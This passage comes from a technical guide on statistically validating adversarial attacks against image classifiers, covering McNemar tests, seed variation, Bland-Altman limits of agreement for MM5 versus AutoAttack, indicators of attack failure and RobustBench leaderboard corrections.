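When the attacks disagree on only a few images, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to this exact test below 25 disagreements. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found the exact test too cautious and preferred a "mid-p" version, which counts half the probability of the observed split. If the reference attack alone succeeds on nine images and the new attack alone succeeds on two, the exact p-value is 0.065 and the mid-p value is 0.039. Researchers should choose the version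 before they see the counts, since the choice can determine whether a result is significant at the usual 5% level.

The exact test can give a p-value below 5% only if there are at least six disagreements, even when all of them favour the same attack. Melamed and colleagues report that MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, so every disagreement favours MALT on all nine models. MALT's lead was seven images on one CIFAR-100 model and four or fewer on the others, so only one model has a p-value below 5%. Even that result is approximate, because Melamed and colleagues left out some of MALT's extra successes on CIFAR-100 to exclude the effect of random starts.

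Small test sets can also miss real differences. In a simulated example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), two classifiers truly differ by two points. With 500 test items, McNemar's test detects this difference only about a quarter of the time, and when it does, the measured difference is on average 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 items, it detects the difference nearly 80% of the time. These figures are for classifiers that disagree on about a tenth of the items. If two attacks disagree on only one or two images in a hundred, the test needs far fewer images to detect the same difference.

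The confidence interval for the gap between two attacks is a better basis than McNemar's test for claiming that they are about equally strong. Suppose researchers will accept a gap of up to 0.5 points between MM5 and AutoAttack. In the nested case above, McNemar's test gives overwhelming evidence that MM5 is weaker, but the 95% interval for the gap is 0.13 to 0.31 points, so MM5 passes validation. In the mixed case, the test shows no significant difference, but the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.51, so MM5 narrowly fails.

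### Random starts and seeds

Many attacks make random choices, such as PGD's starting point or the position of the squares in Square Attack. A seed is a number that fixes these choices so that a run can be repeated. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was between 0 and 0.018 percentage points, or less than two images in 10,000. The set of fooled images may vary more than this, since two runs can fool the same number of images without fooling the same ones.

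Software versions can affect results more than random seeds do. Croce and colleagues found that using different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of the 5,000 images. Both attacks should therefore run in the same software environment.

Variation this small still matters when two attacks are nearly tied. Gao and colleagues give MM+'s robust accuracy on the ResNet-18 as 46.11% in one place and 46.12% in another. MM+ leads the targeted AutoAttack by one image only if the lower figure is correct. Their pseudocode starts every search from the clean image, which would make the attack repeatable, but they mention a random start when describing the experiments.

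An upper bound on robust accuracy can count every success from several runs, because each successful image proves an error no matter how many attempts it took. If each run has a 10% chance of fooling the model on a given image, ten independent runs have a 65% chance and thirty have a 96% chance. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random starts on the k-winners-take-all network, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40%, which means the original run had missed more than 1,000 errors.

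Those extra runs count towards the attack's total compute. Thirty runs of Square Attack at AutoAttack's setting take up to 150,000 queries per image, compared with 5,000 for one run. Researchers who run a new attack with five seeds, count a success on any of them, and compare the result with one run of the reference attack should report the time for all five runs. Otherwise, even two copies of the same attack could appear to differ in strength.

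A second run of the reference attack with a new seed is a useful control. Suppose it fools the model on 15 images that the first run missed. If a new attack that uses similar compute also succeeds on 15 images that the first run missed, it has added no more than the second run did.

### Reporting the union and deciding what to keep

The union of two attacks counts an image as an error if either attack succeeds. For the plain and DLR versions, the union contains 5,221 images, which gives a pooled robust accuracy of 47.79%. A full report would give each attack's own robust accuracy (47.81% and 49.22%), the two exclusive counts (143 and 2), the pooled figure and the total compute. The union should be reported separately, because crediting it to the new attack would hide how much the reference contributed.

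Adding an attack cannot shrink the union, but the benefit tends to fall as the pool grows. Liu, Peng and Tang prove this image by image in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). A new attack adds an image only if every attack already in the pool has missed it, and a larger pool leaves fewer such images. Their method, AutoAE, repeatedly adds the attack that gains the most successes per extra step, and stops when the best candidate adds nothing. They fix all seeds so that random variation does not affect the choice.

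By this measure, DLR is hardly worth adding to the plain version. It would run for up to 180 steps on each of the 4,781 surviving images and add two successes, which is up to about 430,000 steps per extra success. Adding the plain version to DLR would take about 6,200 steps per extra success. All six rescalings together would add at most 15 images to the plain version's total, because the two equivalent ones add the same five images.

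Running the attack for longer gains more than adding DLR, for about the same extra computation. With a step size of 1/255, doubling the nine-target attack from 20 steps to 40 fooled 68 more images. Gao and colleagues similarly advise people with spare compute to combine different rescalings of a strong attack before adding a range of weak ones.

The two images that only DLR fooled prove that the plain attack missed errors, but finding only two doesn't mean that few remain. Raising the step size from 0.003 to 2/255 lowered robust accuracy under the nine-target attack to 46.43%, so that attack fooled at least 136 images that had survived both 20-step attacks. The plain and DLR versions search similarly and miss many of the same errors.

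An attack that is much weaker overall can still succeed on many images where a stronger one fails. In Croce and Hein's test of the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack was by far the strongest single attack, but the gradient attacks succeeded on 194 images that it missed. Dropping them because of their lower success rate would have raised the measured robust accuracy by almost two percentage points. An attack that adds only a handful of images on an ordinary adversarially trained model may therefore be worth keeping for models that might mask their gradients.

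## Checking many models at once with an agreement plot

A new attack can match the reference attack on one model and fall short on another. MM5 came within about 0.2 points of the targeted AutoAttack on two CIFAR-10 models but trailed it by 1.3 points on SVHN. An agreement plot shows many such comparisons at once. Each point is a model, with its robust accuracy under the reference attack on the horizontal axis and under the new attack on the vertical axis.

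### Reading the plot

If the two attacks give a model the same robust accuracy, its point lies on the line y = x. The gap is the point's height above that line. If the point is above the line, the reference found more errors, so the new attack must have missed some. The reverse is true if the point is below the line.

Both coordinates are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the true value is at most the smaller of the two. A point on the line doesn't show that either figure is right. For example, if a new attack shared AutoAttack's weakness, the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 would fall on the line with both figures about 50 percentage points too high.

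Both attacks need the same epsilon, which is easy to get wrong when the reference figures come from a leaderboard. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard lists several models tested at 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is about 0.0314. One of them, trained with self-adaptive training, is listed at 53.34% robust accuracy. Li and colleagues, whose benchmark uses the full 8/255, measured 52.9% under AutoAttack and 53.0% under MM5. Comparing their MM5 result with the leaderboard's figure would make MM5 look 0.3 points stronger than AutoAttack, although it is 0.1 points weaker at the same epsilon.

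The plot also needs many models. Croce and colleagues note that researchers often test new attacks on just one or two well-known defences, and that some attacks may now be overfitted to them. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the best and second-best attacks on record differed by only 0.03 points. RobustBench provides a collection of downloadable models, partly as a larger testbed for new attacks.

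### MM5 on 103 public models

Li and colleagues used that collection to check MM5 before adopting it for OODRobustBench. They compared MM5 with AutoAttack on the original test images for every public RobustBench model in three settings. Their model list has 103 models: 66 for CIFAR-10 trained for the l-infinity norm, 19 for CIFAR-10 trained for l2, and 18 for ImageNet trained for l-infinity.

Almost all the points lay close to the line. The mean gap was 0.16 points, or 16 images in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points. This mean is close to the gaps of 0.17 and 0.22 points that Gao and colleagues measured on their own CIFAR-10 models. Two models stood out above the line, and Li and colleagues re-tested them with the slower MM+.

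The appendix pools the three settings, but other published figures allow a rough breakdown. Li and colleagues' results tables list robust accuracies for many of these models, and RobustBench publishes its own. For ImageNet, the table below uses five models on which Li and colleagues ran both attacks as part of a smaller test:

| Setting | Models compared | Mean gap | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
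| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 20 | +0.17 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 8 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.1 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 5 | +0.40 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

Weighting these means by the number of models in each setting gives 0.18 points, consistent with the pooled result. MM5 seems to be nearly as strong as AutoAttack under l2 and somewhat weaker on ImageNet, a difference the overall mean doesn't show.

The two extremes in the first row need care. The gap of −0.5 is on a model trained with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, and is another that RobustBench tested at 0.031. The gap of +1.4 is on a model that combines two networks. Li and colleagues give it 69.5% and do not name it as an outlier, while the model table published with Croce and colleagues' software gives 68.06%. That table lists the lowest figure from any evaluation, so 68.06% may come from an attack other than AutoAttack.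 If so, the MM5 and AutoAttack figures for this model could agree and both be at least 1.4 points too high.

### Why correlation is not agreement

It is tempting to sum up such a plot with a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The line can be any straight line, however, and need not be y = x. Suppose attack X overstates every model's robust accuracy by exactly five points, while attack Y is never more than half a point off:

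| Model | AutoAttack | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 70% | 75% | 70.0% |
| Correlation with AutoAttack | | 1 | 0.9998 |

Correlation favours X, which is useless as a substitute for AutoAttack.

Bland and Altman (1986) made this argument about medical instruments in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using two different flow meters. The correlation was 0.94, but one meter could read about 80 litres a minute below the other or 76 above it, which is too much for clinical use. They add that a significance test for the correlation is irrelevant, because it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same thing were unrelated.

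Correlation also depends on how widely the models' robust accuracies vary. The 75 defended CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench's l-infinity table range from 41.44% to 73.71%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If the gaps between a new attack's results and AutoAttack's varied around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the new attack would often be off by three or four points, but the correlation would still be about 0.96. Adding the table's one undefended model, which has a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack and presumably under the new attack too, would raise the correlation to 0.98, even though the attack's results on the other models would be unchanged.

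Rank correlations have the same weakness. The 20 CIFAR-10 models in the breakdown above have the same order under MM5 as on RobustBench, so Kendall's tau is 1, even though the two figures for one model differ by 1.4 points.

Two papers from 2026 report this kind of agreement with AutoAttack. Talluri reports a tau of 0.82 for the attack-free score described earlier, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.93. The test used ten models, which form 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.82 means that about four pairs were in the wrong order. The interval corresponds to about two to six pairs. Talluri repeated the test with five random seeds, but on the same ten models.

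*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) ranks images instead of models. On 500 images, PGD with 20 steps and five restarts produced almost the same difficulty ranking as AutoAttack (tau 0.984). Part of any such agreement comes from the images themselves, since difficulty rankings from different models agreed at an average tau of 0.82, and a baseline that used the difficulty of the unaltered images reached 0.79.

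### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman's alternative is to analyse the differences themselves. They proposed the method in a statistics journal in 1983 and rewrote it for doctors in 1986. They start with the plot against y = x, but note that the points usually lie so close to the line that the differences are hard to see. On an agreement plot 10 centimetres wide that runs from 0% to 100%, a gap of 0.8 percentage points is only 0.8 millimetres.

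Their second plot puts the difference between the two methods on the vertical axis and their average on the horizontal axis, so the vertical scale can be as fine as needed. They advise against using either method alone for the horizontal axis, because that method's error is also part of the difference and the two axes would appear related even if they were not. The plot also shows whether the differences grow or shrink as models become more robust.

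If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Bland and Altman call the ends of this range the limits of agreement. For MM5 they are

$$0.16 \pm 1.96 \times 0.32 = -0.47 \ \text{to} \ +0.79.$$

On a similar new model, MM5 should therefore give a robust accuracy between about half a point below AutoAttack's and 0.8 points above it. Someone testing one model needs this range, which is much wider than the 95% confidence interval for the mean gap (0.10 to 0.22 points).

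The limits are estimates too, and Bland and Altman give the standard error of each as roughly the square root of 3s²/n, where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of pairs. With 103 models this is 0.05 points, so the 95% interval for the upper limit is 0.68 to 0.90.

Two methods can also agree poorly because one of them gives different results each time it runs. This is unlikely here, since the standard deviation of AutoAttack's robust accuracy was at most 0.018 points when Croce and colleagues changed its random seed. Nearly all of the 0.32 must come from something else, such as differences in how well the two attacks work on particular models or in the settings used to run them.

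### When the gaps are one-sided

The limits assume that gaps are spread symmetrically around their mean, which is doubtful for MM5. MM5 resembles a shortened version of one of AutoAttack's four component attacks, so it seldom finds many errors that the full ensemble misses, but it can fall far behind on a model that needs a longer search.

The published figures for the 20 CIFAR-10 models are consistent with this. Half the gaps are below 0.1 points, while the largest are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4. Only the TRADES model lies more than 0.1 points below the line, possibly because of the smaller epsilon. A normal distribution with MM5's mean and standard deviation would give nearly a third of models negative gaps and would produce a gap of 1.4 about once in 20,000 models. The lower limit of −0.47 therefore probably makes MM5 look stronger than it ever is, and the upper limit is a poor guide to its worst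 failures.

Bland and Altman recommend drawing a histogram of the differences to check for this. If the histogram is lopsided, researchers can use percentiles of the differences as the limits. Gerke (2020), in *Nonparametric Limits of Agreement in Method Comparison Studies*, used simulations to compare six ways of estimating these percentiles. A simple method that averages the two observations closest to the desired percentile did best in small samples.

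With 103 models, Gerke's formula puts the upper limit between the second- and third-largest gaps. The limit is therefore the same whether MM5 overstates the worst model's robust accuracy by one point or by 30, so an agreement plot should name the worst models and give their gaps as well as the limits. The formula needs at least 40 observations, so it could give separate limits for the 66 CIFAR-10 l-infinity models but not for the 19 l2 or 18 ImageNet models.

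### How large a gap is acceptable

Statistics cannot settle whether a gap of 0.79 points is small enough. Bland and Altman say this depends on what the measurement is for, and that researchers should ideally decide what gap is acceptable before seeing the results. In their example, an error of 10 litres a minute would not affect a patient's treatment, but an error of 100 might.

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how much robustness models lose on shifted data. For CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, the average loss is 18 points, so an error of 0.79 points would hardly change the conclusion. A leaderboard needs much more precision. In RobustBench's table of 75 defended models, there are 74 pairs of neighbours:

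| Distance between neighbours | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.16 points, MM5's mean gap | 29 |
| 0.16 to 0.78 points | 33 |
| 0.79 points or more | 12 |

If the new attack overstated every model's robust accuracy by the same amount, the ranking would not change. Two neighbouring models swap only if the attack overstates the lower one more than the higher one, by a margin larger than the distance between them. If MM5 overstated the lower model by 0.79 points and measured the higher one correctly, 62 of the 74 neighbouring pairs could swap, including the top two models, which are 0.61 points apart.

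That is the worst case for each pair. If the gaps were independent and normally distributed with MM5's standard deviation, about 20 pairs would swap. The true number is probably lower, because most of MM5's gaps are close together. But one badly overrated model can pass many others where scores are close. An overstatement of 0.79 points would lift the 18th-place model to 15th and the 50th-place model to 40th.

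The same reasoning applies to the trimmed AutoAttack that Wang used to compare models. The comparison is reliable only if trimming raises every model's measured robust accuracy by about the same amount. An average rise of half a point can't show whether it does.

### Choosing the models

A plot with 103 points may provide much less evidence than 103 independent tests. The 75 defended models in RobustBench's table come from 45 papers, and one paper supplied five of them. Sixty use some form of WideResNet, a family of wide convolutional networks, and three are vision transformers. If a new attack works badly against one training method, it will probably work badly against every model trained that way. Several points may therefore reflect a single weakness of the attack if they lie above the line, or a single success if they lie on it.

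This makes the confidence intervals above too narrow. If the 103 models gave only as much information as 50 independent ones, the interval for MM5's upper limit would widen from 0.68–0.90 to 0.63–0.94. Researchers can allow for this by keeping one model from each paper, or by resampling whole papers when estimating uncertainty. They should also leave out any models they used to tune the attack.

Using RobustBench also favours AutoAttack. The leaderboard ranks defences mainly by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so a defence whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates will rank too high, and developers have a reason to keep whichever version of a model does best against it. Croce and colleagues invite outside evaluations because they recognise that defences may adapt to AutoAttack. An agreement plot may not reveal the problem if the new attack works much as AutoAttack does. MM5 also uses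 gradients and a margin loss, so it may overestimate the robustness of the same defences, and their points would stay near the line.

### What the plot leaves out

Li and colleagues exclude the same kinds of model as RobustBench does, such as those with zero gradients. The downloadable models cover an even narrower range. The early leaderboard listed 12 defended CIFAR-10 models with l-infinity robust accuracies of 40.22% or less under AutoAttack. The later table of downloadable models includes none of them, and its lowest robust accuracy for a defended model is 41.44%.

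The missing models include the k-winners-take-all network described earlier. Its point would probably lie far above the line because MM5 relies on gradients, so the plot lacks the kind of model most likely to expose a weak attack.

Undefended models would not fill this hole, because they would cluster in the bottom-left corner. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities besides accuracy, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Any working attack would do much the same. Adding 103 of these models with a gap of zero would halve MM5's mean gap to 0.08 points without making the attack any stronger.

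The limits of agreement do not apply to other datasets either. MM5's gap of 1.33 points on SVHN is well above the upper limit of 0.79, but the plot contains no SVHN models.

OODRobustBench covers 706 models, about 600 of which were not in the plot's comparison with AutoAttack. Li and colleagues trained most of these themselves, using 20 network designs that range from the older VGG to EfficientNet and ConvMixer. They used Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, TRADES and a variant of each. MM5 has mostly done well on models trained in these ways, but the plot provides little direct evidence for the other network designs.

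## When an attack looks too weak: diagnosis and stronger fallbacks

Two of the 103 models in the agreement plot stood out above the line, one trained by Ding and colleagues (2020) and the other by Xu and colleagues (2023). Li and colleagues re-tested both with MM+, which tries nine target classes for 100 steps each instead of five for 20, and report results close to AutoAttack's. They could make this comparison because they already had AutoAttack results for both models. They had none for about 600 of the 706 models in their benchmark, so checking those requires a sign of a weak attack that does not depend on AutoAttack.

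### What the MM+ re-test fixed

Gao and colleagues timed the attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where MM+ took 7.8 times as long as MM5 and about a quarter as long as AutoAttack. At those speeds, attacking one model on 80 test sets of 10,000 images would take about 4 hours with MM5, 32 hours with MM+ and 133 hours with AutoAttack. Re-testing two models takes little time, but running MM+ everywhere would have made the dataset-shift tests take almost eight times as long.

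Li and colleagues don't label any figures as MM+ results. Their results table lists 64.7% for Xu and colleagues' model, compared with 63.89% under AutoAttack on RobustBench, but they don't say which attack produced the 64.7%. The 0.8-point gap is the gap before the re-test if the attack was MM5, or the gap that remained afterward if it was MM+.

They also don't mention re-testing the two-network model with the 1.4-point gap. The leaderboard shows that its lower figure, 68.06%, comes from AutoAttack itself. Unless the two teams tested different versions of the model, MM5 was too weak there.

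Re-testing only the models where MM5 disagrees with AutoAttack biases the agreement statistics. If MM5's gap on Ding and colleagues' model had been 2 points, that one model would account for about a third of the variance in all 103 gaps. Replacing its figure with an MM+ result near the average gap would lower the upper limit of agreement from 0.79 to about 0.66 points. MM5 would appear more reliable, but only because AutoAttack's results had shown which figure to replace. The narrower limit would not apply to a model without an AutoAttack result. Agreement statistics should therefore use the original MM5 figures, with the MM+ results listed separately.

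The selection also leaves out models on which both attacks are too weak. It treats models unequally as well, because re-testing can only lower a model's robust accuracy, while a model that MM5 overrates by 0.4 points keeps that advantage if it isn't re-tested.

### A trigger that needs no reference result

A fairer rule applies the same small test to every model. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 images survive MM5. Researchers can run MM+ on 500 randomly chosen survivors. Each success stands for ten images in the full set, or 0.1 points of robust accuracy. If MM+ succeeds on five or more, they re-test the model in full with MM+.

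If MM+ would lower the model's robust accuracy by one point, the expected number of successes is ten, and the rule triggers about 97% of the time. If MM+ would lower it by only 0.2 points, roughly its advantage on Gao and colleagues' ResNet-18, the expected number is two, and the rule triggers about 5% of the time. Attacking the sample takes at most 450,000 gradient steps, slightly fewer than one ordinary MM5 run on the full test set. For a benchmark that attacks each model 80 times, this adds about 1% to the computation.

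MM+ follows gradients, so this rule cannot detect gradient masking. Running Square Attack on the same 500 images partly addresses this weakness. At AutoAttack's setting of 5,000 queries per image, it would add about another 3%.

Some models in this benchmark could plausibly mask gradients. Talluri cites work from 2025 showing that TRADES can cause masking at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, the weight on its robustness term. Li and colleagues trained 15 models for each of their 20 network designs, six of them with TRADES or a variant of it. Talluri's software screens for masking before it runs any attack that needs a lot of compute. Of the configurations it flagged, 92% did mask gradients, but this figure does not measure how many masked models it missed.

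### Finding the cause

When a model triggers the rule, the right fallback depends on the cause. An attack that stopped too early needs more steps rather than a new loss, but more steps will not help if the gradient is zero. The checks below start with the quickest. Most of them appear in Carlini and colleagues' 2019 advice on evaluating defences.

The first check is to plot the loss at every step for a few dozen images on which the attack failed. If the curve is flat from the start, the gradient is probably zero. If the loss is still improving at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If it jumps up and down, the gradients are probably noisy or the step size is too large. If it improves and then levels off, the attack has converged, though possibly to a poor solution.

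The next check is to keep doubling the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling, and then add restarts. Each new run needs only the images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An attack with Auto-PGD's step-size rule has to start again from step one when the number of steps increases, because its checkpoints depend on the total. If MM starts from the clean image, a restart repeats the same search unless the researchers add random noise.

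The third check is to raise epsilon and see whether robust accuracy falls to zero. A working attack fools the model on every image once epsilon is large enough, so if the curve levels off above zero, the attack is faulty. Robust accuracy should also never rise as epsilon grows, since every perturbed image allowed at a smaller epsilon is also allowed at a larger one.

The fourth check is a black-box attack such as Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. It has less information than a gradient attack, so it should find fewer errors. If it succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradients are probably misleading. Researchers can also build adversarial examples on a similar model with useful gradients and test them on the model being evaluated.

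The last check is to switch the loss, for example from the margin loss to cross-entropy or DLR. This can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the loss curve, since an attack can converge smoothly while optimizing the wrong objective. Talluri describes a related failure called imbalanced gradients, in which one term of the loss dominates and pushes the attack in a poor direction. Margin Decomposition, an attack designed for this problem, was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

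### Indicators of Attack Failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these checks into automatic measurements. Each of their six indicators detects one way that a gradient attack can fail, and each has a matching remedy:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth substitute for the faulty component when computing the gradient |
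| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but ends on an image that the model gets right | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement comes in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
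| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence, with a suitable loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on epsilon | Change the loss |

The remedy for unavailable gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence rounds each colour value before classifying the image. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. BPDA keeps the rounding when computing the model's output but ignores it when computing the gradient, so the attack again has a direction to follow.

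Two of the indicators need a formula. For unstable predictions, Pintor and colleagues draw 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001 from the image and compute

$$V(x) = \min\left( \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|, \; 1 \right),$$

where L₀ is the loss at the image and Lᵢ is the loss at the i-th random point. The indicator triggers if V is at least 0.1. For incomplete optimisation, they use the lowest loss found up to each step, because in their notation the attack tries to make the loss smaller:

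$$D(x) = \frac{\hat L^{(n-10)} - \hat L^{(n)}}{\max \hat L - \min \hat L}.$$

If the lowest loss is 10 at the start, 2.5 with ten steps left and 2.0 at the end, D is 0.5/8, or about 6%, and the indicator triggers. The ten-step window suits attacks that run for about 100 steps. On a 20-step attack such as MM5, the window would cover half the search and the indicator would trigger on almost any image, so such an attack needs a shorter window and a new threshold.

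Silent success is a common programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most popular Python attack libraries. AutoAttack has a similar problem when researchers use it on one model to create images for attacking another. If it fails on the first model, it returns the original image, even though one of its altered images might have fooled the second.

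The procedure starts with the first two indicators on ten images, because running the full attack is pointless if the gradients are unusable. After the attack, the next three indicators show which images need another run and what to change. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators has triggered, the researchers check the unconstrained attack on ten images. Pintor and colleagues point out that even a result with no triggered indicator is only an upper bound.

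#### Seven defences re-evaluated

Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The figures are robust accuracies, and the last column shows the result after applying the remedies:

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
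| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Neural network with a reject option | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

With 100 images, the standard error can reach five percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the changes from the first column to the last are far too large to be sampling error. Two control models, one undefended and one with ordinary adversarial training, triggered no indicators. Their accuracy under PGD was 0% and 48%, respectively.

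Some of the remedies were simple. The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble used only ten steps of PGD, and increasing this to 100 reduced robust accuracy from 48% to zero. For defensive distillation, the attack only had to use the logits instead of the probabilities. The original attack on JPEG compression targeted the network without accounting for the compression, so many of its images fooled the undefended network but not the defended one. BPDA and a loss that rewarded confident errors removed almost all of the apparent robustness.

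The k-winners-take-all network took much more work because its loss changes so abruptly that Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 random samples. Even then, two indicators triggered on some images, which suggests that the remaining 9% robust accuracy was too high. The network's developers had reported 52.4%, and Croce and colleagues reached 7.40% by restarting Square Attack. RobustBench also cites an adaptive attack that left a different model of this type with 0.16%.

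No single loss worked best on all seven defences. DLR broke defensive distillation, where cross-entropy failed completely, but cross-entropy was far stronger on the detector and on the network with a reject option. The reject-option network often gives all classes nearly the same score, which makes DLR's denominator extremely small and the loss useless. A fallback that always switches to DLR would have failed on two of the seven defences.

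#### An indicator that triggers too easily

Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six defences with good reputations, including Ding and colleagues' model. All six triggered the unconstrained attack indicator. The researchers conclude that the existing evaluations of these models are unreliable.

Later results give little support for that conclusion. Five of the six defences are on RobustBench, and no attack recorded there has brought their robust accuracy more than 0.06 points below AutoAttack's figure. The indicator counts a defence as affected if the unlimited attack fails on even one of ten images. Such a failure proves that the search can get stuck, but not that the attack missed an error within the much smaller range of 8/255.

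The indicator would not have singled out the model on which MM5 failed either. With Auto-PGD, it triggered on two of ten images for Ding and colleagues' model and on between three and all ten for each of the other five models. It is mainly useful as a reason to try another loss or a longer search.

### When AutoAttack needs a fallback

AutoAttack can also be too weak. Square Attack found so many extra errors on the k-winners-take-all network that Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack's code. The warning appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images in 10,000. Other warnings appear if a model violates one of RobustBench's entry conditions.

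Those conditions exist because no standard attack has proved reliable on the excluded defences:

- A model must in general have non-zero gradients. Without them, an attack has to rely on weaker gradient-free search or on BPDA, which someone must adapt to each defence.
- Its calculation must be deterministic. A randomised model can classify the same image differently each time, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and the noise makes both gradient and black-box attacks less effective.
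- It must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive, and attacks usually need a loss designed by hand.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees, and they accept new attacks of any kind as additional evidence.

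A model can satisfy all three conditions and still mask its gradients. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a fully differentiable network placed in front of a classifier made gradient attacks fail. Square Attack can help with a single model of this kind, but according to the paper, black-box attacks can be weak against a randomised ensemble of them. The 0.2-point warning may then not appear, because Square Attack fails along with the gradient attacks.

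#### Corrections on the leaderboard

In April 2026, RobustBench's l-infinity leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had 99 entries. For 16 of them, another evaluation had found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack. Eleven of these corrections came from developers who added MultiTargeted, the earlier attack from which MM takes its loss, and they range from 0.01 to 0.13 points. The other five are larger:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known figure | Difference |
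|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger version | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 |
| MeanSparse, smaller version | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.37 |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 |

MeanSparse removes small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. It replaces feature values close to their average with the average, which blocks the gradient. Auto-PGD with BPDA gets past this block, so the 75.28% that Bunzel lists as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is more than two points too high.

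The correction also reverses the conclusion about whether the defence works. MeanSparse and the Neural ODE model, which adds a block that solves a differential equation, both build on networks that have their own leaderboard entries. RobustBench shows the same pattern for MeanSparse on CIFAR-100:

| Addition | Original network, best known figure | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known figure |
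|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger version | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, smaller version | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seems to improve robustness by one to five points under AutoAttack, but each modified model is less robust under the best known attack than the network it was built on. The comparison is not completely even, since the modified models faced attacks designed for them. However, the original networks have no added component for an adaptive attack to get around, and extra attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks have seldom lowered measured robustness by more than a tenth of a point.

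The attack on the Neural ODE model is an easy fallback for defences of this type. In addition to running AutoAttack, the researchers used Auto-PGD to create adversarial examples on the original network and then tried them on the modified one. Anyone evaluating a component added to an existing model can do the same, and the transferred attack doesn't need a gradient through the new component.

The warning flag caught only some of these problems. An older copy of the table, which Carlini used as a test question for language models, flags the Neural ODE and k-winners-take-all models but not MixedNUTS, which combines several networks. That copy predates MeanSparse, whose entries on the later leaderboard appear to have no flag. The MixedNUTS developers found the lower figure themselves with Adaptive AutoAttack, which searches over many attack settings and losses. Pintor and colleagues describe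 this method as somewhat stronger than AutoAttack but needing much more computation.

Of the 99 entries, 32 have the status "unknown" because nobody has recorded whether the warning would appear. Ding and colleagues' model is one of them. When MM5 and AutoAttack disagree on such a model, rerunning AutoAttack with its current warnings would be a useful first step.

### Checks with known answers

Validating an attack only against other attacks can miss an error that all of them miss. Researchers can avoid this by testing the attack on a problem whose answer they already know.

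#### Exact verification

For each image, an exact verifier either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. In many networks, each hidden unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes which units output zero, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve exactly. The verifier searches through the possible combinations, ruling out whole groups at a time. The number of combinations can double with every undecided unit, so exact verification works only on small networks or ones trained to be easier to verify.

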